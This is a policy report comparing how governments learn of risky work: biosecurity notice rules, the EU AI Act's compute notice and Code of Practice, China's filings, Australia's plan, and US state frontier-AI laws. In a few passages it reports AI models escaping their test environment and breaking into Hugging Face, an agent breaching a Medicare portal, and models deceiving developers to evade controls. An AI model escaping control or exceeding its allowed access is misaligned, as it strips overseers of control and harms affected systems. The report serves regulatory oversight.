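In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the select agent programme about planned work that could make the COVID-19 virus more dangerous. Seven months later, the government added certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to the programme's list. Notice worked here as its supporters hope, because officials learned of a planned experiment and changed the rules for everyone. But the new entry was narrow. The rules did not cover a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus that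 Boston University researchers described in October 2022, because it contained no material from the original SARS virus.

### The horsepox virus

In 2017 the public learned that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, and his colleagues had rebuilt the horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that no longer seems to circulate in nature. The project cost about $100,000 and was funded by Tonix, a US drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics mainly feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated decades earlier.

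The US policies of 2012 and 2014 did not apply to a privately funded horsepox project at a Canadian university. Federal funding alone would not have changed that, because the policies covered recreating an extinct or eradicated agent only if it was on a list of 15, which included smallpox but not horsepox. The select agent rules did not apply either, because the work took place in Canada and horsepox was not on their list.

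The table below imagines the same privately funded project in the United States.

| Rule | At a university with federal life science grants | At a company with no federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Policies of 2012 and 2014 | No notice, because horsepox is not listed | No notice |
| HHS review of 2017 | No review, because nobody has asked HHS for money | No review |
| Select agent rules | No registration, because horsepox is not listed | No registration, for the same reason |
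| Policy of 2026 | A yearly report, if the work meets the definition | No notice, though the policy encourages an internal review |

The 2026 policy comes closest to covering the case because it includes the recreation of any extinct agent, but the university would have to decide whether the project could have serious consequences for society. Such consequences can include an "information hazard", which fits the fear that the work would help someone make smallpox. A company without federal money would still have no duty to tell anyone.

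Canada does license laboratories that handle human pathogens, whoever funds them. A World Health Organization committee that discussed the project in November 2016 recorded that Evans's laboratory had told the authorities and sought their approval, but that the authorities may not have fully appreciated the significance of his work. Officials received notice, so the weakness in Canada was more in how they understood it.

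### What the audits found

According to GAO, as of July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects to the highest level of review, an HHS group set up in 2017. Researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth received no money. Over much of the same period, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents listed in the dual-use policies. Most work on a dangerous microbe does not make it more dangerous, so the small number of referrals does not prove that NIH missed projects it should have referred.

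There was good reason to suspect it might have. The HHS group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials called the criteria clear, but the NIH institute that funded most of this research had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. In January 2023, GAO asked HHS to define the phrase, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

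HHS also kept the membership of the review group secret, partly because staff had received threats, so outsiders could not judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise. The AI framework of 2026 has the same problem. HHS did publish short descriptions of the projects it reviewed, which the White House has not done for AI models.

The best-known dispute over a failure to report concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with NIH money. NIH decided the project fell outside the 2017 review because nobody had shown that the new bat viruses infected humans. After EcoHealth reported building hybrid viruses, NIH added a grant condition requiring it to stop work on any hybrid that grew much faster than the original virus and to tell NIH. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, while EcoHealth maintained it had included the result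 in a 2018 progress report. One of its later progress reports was about two years late. HHS eventually barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

The condition on EcoHealth's grant was sensible because it specified a measurable result that would trigger a notice. But NIH relied on the researchers to measure the result and recognise its importance, and on its own staff to read the reports and follow up on missing ones. The penalty was severe for an organisation that depended on grants, though it would have meant little to a company with private investors.

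White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was done privately, without federal money. HHS may not know that a private laboratory exists if the laboratory holds no select agents. In 2009 GAO recommended that a single body keep track of all high-security laboratories, but the White House disagreed. In 2016 the government's own biosecurity advisory board recommended finding ways to oversee the most dangerous research regardless of who pays for it. The 2026 policy assigned that problem to a working group.

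None of the publications that GAO reviewed for its 2026 audit identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research, although some described a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as possible. This does not show whether oversight prevented one. There may have been little to prevent, or researchers may have avoided the riskiest experiments because they expected a review.

### What AI rules could borrow

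An AI developer could set up a review committee like a university's. Its members would know the project, could see early test results and would not have to send sensitive details outside the company. Anthropic did something somewhat similar when it held a 24-hour review before its staff began using Mythos. But a company's reviewers work for the business whose launch they might delay. The 2026 biology policy requires committees of at least five people with no conflict of interest in the research they review, and allows random checks of projects that researchers say are not covered. An AI rule would need similar protections, or a government might hear only about the models that companies were happy to report.

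Biology's practice of requiring notice both before the work and after an unexpected result would also suit AI. A developer could describe a planned training run and the abilities it expects the model to have, then report within, say, 24 hours if it found an unexpected dangerous ability in testing. The second notice may matter more for AI, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. But the rule would have to require tests, which Biden's order did not, because otherwise a company could avoid the second notice by not testing.

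Funding is a much weaker basis for AI rules because few private developers depend on research grants. The government could still require notice from companies that sell it AI services, academics with federal grants, and anyone who uses publicly funded supercomputers. Contract terms would reach several of the largest developers without a new law. But even a leading developer may turn down a government contract, as Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms shows. Funding conditions also wouldn't reach a start-up with private investors and no government customers, or a person training a model at home.

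A rule based on possession, like the select agent rules, would cover those developers, but AI has no equivalent of the list of agents. A pathogen keeps its name and many of its properties for years, whereas new models appear every few weeks and anyone with the weights can change what a model does. An AI rule would have to describe dangerous abilities instead, as the 2026 biology policy describes dangerous outcomes, and developers would face the same uncertainty about whether the rule covered them.

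Enforcement would also be harder. Inspectors can visit a laboratory, count its samples and check who has access to the freezer. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may hold identical copies on ordinary computers, and a duty to register every copy would be almost impossible to enforce. Registration makes more sense for the few organisations that hold the weights of the most capable unreleased models. Officials could inspect their security and require notice before anyone published or transferred the weights.

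## Filing duties in the European Union, China and Australia

The European Union and China already require AI developers to file with a regulator, even if they take no public money and export nothing. The EU duty depends mainly on a model's size, and a developer may have to give notice before training begins. The Chinese duty depends on whether the developer offers a service to the public. Australia announced its own scheme in November 2026 but has not yet turned it into law.

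### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act puts basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact.

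Article 51 puts a model in the heavier category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Nobody can check that before the model exists, so the Act presumes that any model whose total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can update the threshold. It is currently a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and a cluster just large enough to be reportable under that order would pass it in about three days, running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

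Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, so they can know before they start that a model will meet the requirement.

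Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. A company that books its chips in March for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in June should therefore notify the Commission in March or early April. The provider can base the estimate on the hardware it plans to use or on the model's size and the amount of data, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The total includes pre-training, later training and the generation of artificial training data, but not computing used only to test the model. The US proposal of 2024 had left unclear whether generating artificial data counted.

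A 30 per cent margin matters for models near the threshold, because a provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ operations might use almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. In that case, the Act requires the provider to give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. This improves on the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed, under which a company could have finished a training run before its next notice was due.

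The Commission may learn little from the notice beyond the fact that a large model is coming. Under Article 52, a provider must submit "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the requirement, which for most providers means an estimate of compute. The provider does not have to describe its planned safety tests or how it secures the weights, both of which Biden's order covered.

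### Contesting the label, and designation by the Commission

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must send these arguments with the notice, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as amended to July 2026). If they are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the more heavily regulated category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's other duties in the meantime.

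A provider that files before training, as the guidelines call for, has no test results to show that the model is harmless and must rely on forecasts or on the model's narrow design. If it waits for test results, it will probably miss the two-week deadline.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

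The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it can miss small models that are dangerous. Designation helps with this, but most of the evidence for designation comes from models that people are already using. The Commission would struggle to designate an unreleased small model because it would not have received a notice that the model existed.

### Models that never reach the market

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Zhang Ying's (2026) Chinese legal commentary, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, combines this exclusion with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" and concludes that the Act has a structural gap, since the models that went out of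 control in 2026 were in internal testing. The Center for European Policy Analysis reads the Act similarly.

The European Commission interprets the notification duty more broadly, stating that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". The words "will be met" in Article 52 support this reading. A developer has used nearly all of a model's training compute by the time the model launches, so those words would be almost redundant if the duty began only at launch.

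The Commission therefore has the better argument for a model intended for the EU market. Zhang's argument is stronger for a model that the developer never means to release, because a company that never places a model on the market is not its provider. The Act's preamble treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, but it makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to automate its own research could try to rely on that exception. It could also decide to release the model long after training it.

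An incident in July 2026 showed how little the EU might know about such models. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. An earlier notice under Article 52 would have disclosed to the Commission how much computing went into the models, but not the risk that they might escape.

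### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for much more detail than the notice. Signing it is voluntary, but providers who don't sign must show in some other way how they meet the Act's requirements. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires two main documents.

The first is a safety and security framework, which describes how a company assesses and limits risks across all its models. In it, the company states when it will run tests, what level of risk it accepts and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. The framework must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A signatory must finalise its framework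 within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The second document, the model report, describes a single model's abilities and tendencies, the tests the company ran, the safeguards, any reports by outside evaluators, and the company's reasons for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable. For each relevant test, it includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. Such examples would help in cases like Mythos, when some US officials suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

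The model report is due at the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead, so the full evidence can arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model. Even a company that meets the deadline may send the report on launch day, which gives officials no time to study it first. The compute notice is still the Code's earliest warning about a particular model, but it is less detailed than the report.

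OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developers. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed, and most of the best-known American companies have, but several makers of powerful open-weight models have not.

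### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with annual sales under €15 million could in principle be fined more than it sells in a year.

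Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change these dates and left the notice procedure in place.

The AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their heavier duties. Zhang reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers received requests, though the Commission did not publish the full list.

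On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get "their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office relies first on technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers when these are not enough.

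The EU AI Office has limited capacity. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

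No official count of Article 52 notices seems to be public. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. That figure gives a rough idea of how many models the AI Office should know about, but not of how many developers have reported. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. With a complete list, outsiders could check for models they know of and spot a missing notice, at least for released models.

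### China: filing before a public launch

China's regime started with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos an app shows. Rules in force since March 2022 require a company to file an algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means it could influence what people think or bring them together to act. On their own, these rules require the company to notify the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days after launching the service. The company must describe the service and the type of algorithm, and attach its own risk assessment. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number.

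China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make the procedure stricter for generative AI by adding a security assessment for services of the same kind. In practice, a developer must complete a second filing, specific to generative AI, before opening a chatbot to the public.

The developer first runs its own tests on the model. It then sends an application to the provincial office of the CAC, with its assessment, the terms of service, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can try the model themselves. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national CAC, which makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

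A technical document of February 2024 explains the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. When the developer tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

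Chinese officials learn far more about a model's behaviour from these tests than the Commission learns from the EU's compute notice. But the tests mainly cover what a chatbot says to the public. A model that refuses obviously improper questions could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer systems.

The Chinese procedure works like a licence, although its name means "filing". Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it and several competitors. Companies that skip the procedure risk losing the service. The fines in the 2022 algorithm rules are small by comparison, at no more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against unfiled AI products, among other abuses, and by June it had reported action against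 more than 3,500 products.

The CAC counted 302 approved generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. By the later date, local offices had also registered 306 apps built on filed models. The 611 services far outnumber the developers worldwide that could train a frontier model, so most of the filings probably concern fairly ordinary services.

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size or ability. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally for months without having to make this filing.

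Later changes have mostly kept the same trigger and added requirements. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content. The 2024 technical document became a national standard that took effect in November 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but doesn't add a notification duty for frontier models. Draft rules of December 2025 on chatbots that imitate human companions would require another security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds are based on how many people might be affected, which officials can check only after launch, as with the EU's threshold of 10,000 business users.

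### Australia's six proposed duties

Australia's plan grew out of the Medicare portal breach by an OpenAI agent in June 2026. The Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* had announced national AI standards in July, before the breach became known. The government ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced duties for frontier AI companies.

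Six duties would apply to frontier AI companies "seeking to operate" in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. Albanese told reporters that they would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

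A new regulator would enforce the duties with what Albanese called significant penalties. News emerged the day after the announcement that the government was also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the offence as a world first.

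None of this is law yet. Baker McKenzie (2026) expected legislation on the standards to reach Parliament in early 2027, but as of November the government had not set a date. The legislation will have to define "most technologically advanced", which Australia has not yet done; the EU uses a numerical threshold. It must also specify whether a company has to complete an evaluation before offering a model in Australia or only cooperate when the regulator asks.

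The duty to notify incidents would not by itself give Australia notice of a new model before something went wrong. Independent evaluation could provide that notice if the law required it before launch and required the results to be shared with the regulator. Australia also has less leverage over development than the United States, since the leading developers train their models outside Australia and could launch there late or not at all.

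### When the authority does not reply

Article 52 does not require a developer that has notified the European Commission to wait for a reply before training or launching a model. In China, the developer of a public chatbot must wait for a filing number before launch, so a backlog at the filing office delays the release.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | If the authority does not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
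| EU notice | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, expected or reached | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | The developer may proceed |
| EU model report, for signatories of the Code | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | By launch, or up to 15 business days later | The developer may proceed |
| China's algorithm filing | A public service that could influence opinion | Within ten working days after launch | The service is already running |
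| China's generative AI filing | A generative AI service of the same kind | Before public launch | The developer must wait |
| Australia's plan | Operating in Australia as a frontier AI company | Rapid notice of incidents; other timing undecided | Undecided |

The triggers can give opposite results for the same model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion active parameters for each. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. V3 was among the best open-weight models in the world when it came out in December 2024. Under today's EU rules, its compute alone would not require a notice, so the Commission would have to designate it instead. In China, offering V3 to the public as a chatbot requires a filing, as would offering a much weaker model.

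The results reverse for a very large model that its developer plans to sell in Europe next year but for now uses only in its own offices. The developer should already have notified the Commission. A Chinese company in the same position would not have to file anything with the CAC until it prepared to open the service to the public in China.

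## Disclosure and registration under US state laws

In the United States, state laws come closest to the European and Chinese filing duties. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require large developers to publish some safety documents and send others privately to the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the laws a national standard in practice because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

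### Whom California's law covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

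The compute total includes any later training by the same developer. A company that trains one model in four stages of 3 × 10²⁵ operations each reaches 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the law covers it. BIS's 2024 proposal left that case unclear.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers, so a new laboratory with rich investors but few customers is exempt from them. The legislature acknowledges in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more laws may then be needed.

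### What companies must publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks across all its frontier models. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

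The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

Separately from the framework, every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The basic report contains little more than the model's release date, intended uses, supported languages and output types, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes, and the leading companies were already publishing system cards.

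Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, except mainly for development or testing. A limited preview can therefore count as deployment. If Anthropic's Mythos model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by 7 April 2026, when it gave its partners access. It published a system card that day. SB 53 did not require it to publish anything about the model sooner.

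### What companies must tell the state

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The state keeps them confidential, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

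The summary requirement is the part of SB 53 most like a notification duty, since a company may have to report a risk from a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the law does not require the summary to name the model, estimate its training compute or give a planned release date.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summary further, because it covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition arguably excludes a model's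 attack on a hospital network if a criminal closely directs it, because a human is overseeing the model, even though help for human attackers was one of the main worries about Mythos.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to set up internal reporting channels. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes both as a way to get early warnings from the people closest to the work. An engineer could warn the attorney general about an unreleased model months before the company owed a public report, but the state cannot count on anyone doing so.

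### Incidents and fines

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must provide transparency and incident reports but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

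An incident qualifies in one of four ways:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

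The theft of the weights of even the world's most capable model would therefore not be reportable if nobody had yet been hurt. Most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify either. Nobody reported injuries when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to California only if the models had deceived the company in the way the fourth test describes. The federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary, but it is far broader because it covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company.

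### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have given the state notice of very large training runs by requiring developers to send the attorney general a redacted copy of their safety protocol. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Before starting, a developer would have had to write the protocol, secure the model against theft, and build in a way to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol.

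SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general sue over harm caused by a breach. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 does not address that objection, because it kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test for its main duties. It also dropped the pre-training duties.

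Legislators elsewhere also scaled back their bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that the frontier AI bills that followed SB 1047 left out some of its most controversial provisions, including those on developer liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched companies' existing practices had become law. These were easier to pass partly because they required less change from the leading companies.

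### New York registers the companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing some models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul, who complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", signed it in December 2025 only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law.

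The amendments, published by the New York State Senate, use SB 53's two groups of developers and much of its wording, including the four kinds of critical incident. The main differences are a shorter deadline for incident reports, higher fines and a register. A frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They must also send summaries of internal-use risks every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule, whereas a California developer can set its own.

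New York's register resembles a general duty for large developers to identify themselves to the state. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. It files the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's financial regulator. An online registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

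The statement must give the developer's name and any other names it uses in business, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for official enquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only list anyone who owns 50 per cent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes ownership. It also pays a share of the office's running costs.

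The statement does not describe a company's models. A registered company could train three new frontier models before its next renewal without updating the statement, as long as its owners, offices and contacts stayed the same. The register does give officials a contact to call when they hear of a problem. DIGIT will publish the list of registered companies without the contact details, so outsiders can see which companies are missing.

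The act's specific penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, although reports of the portal's opening mentioned million-dollar fines. A company that registered a year late would owe $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue that made it a large developer, plus its unpaid share of costs. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger fines, since they apply to failures to submit required documents. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would proceed against companies that did not register.

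DIGIT's power to write rules may matter more in the long run. The act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and gives incident follow-ups and the submission of safety frameworks as examples. DIGIT could arguably use this clause to require notice before a large training run or before internal deployment. A developer might object in court that the legislature chose to require a report only at deployment.

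### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in early July 2026. It resembles the other two laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Like New York, Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with their contacts and places of business, and to help pay for running the scheme.

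The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, and the fines are on the same scale as New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The audits address a weakness in the other laws. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies are telling the truth or following their own frameworks. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test, but because audits are a year apart, the model might already have been on sale for months.

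### How much arrives before release

The table separates the documents that go to the public from those that go to the state.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Does it give notice of a model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly | No, it covers the company's models in general |
| Transparency report | The public | Before or at deployment | Not necessarily, because the developer may publish it on launch day |
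| Summary of internal-use risks | The state, in confidence | Usually every three months | Sometimes, though it need not name the model |
| Incident report | The state, in confidence | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Only if something goes wrong before release |
| New York registration | The state, which publishes the list of companies | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | No, it describes the company |

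Filing dates largely determine whether the summary of internal-use risks arrives before release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for 42 days before the company's partners got it. If filing dates are about 91 days apart, a 42-day period would include one a little less than half the time. If Anthropic filed at the end of each calendar quarter, the 31 March filing date would have fallen a week before the announcement. On the same schedule, a company that began using a model on 5 April and launched it six weeks later would not have to file until the end of June.

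A summary is also due only if the company has assessed the risk. A large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses risks from internal use, so the company cannot ignore those risks altogether. But it largely decides how often to assess them and which models to examine closely.

These laws provide little advance notice. They don't require developers to report planned training, and developers can wait until launch to provide the only document that must describe a particular model. The EU's compute notice contains less detail but should arrive before training, so EU officials may learn about a Californian company's next model months before California officials do.

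Other states and the federal government may learn even less, because the confidential reports go to the office that collects them. New York's act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies but does not require it to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that DIGIT share them through an existing secure platform for financial regulators. That would help a state without its own law, but the reports could then leak from more places.

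The states have also prepared for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet certain duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. In New York, a developer that reports incidents under such a standard must send the state a copy at the same time.

### The first year

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record, and much of that record is confidential. In January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, and DIGIT is due to do the same a year later. Neither law requires a count of the internal-use reports received. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its framework and transparency reports, but not whether it has sent the state everything it should.

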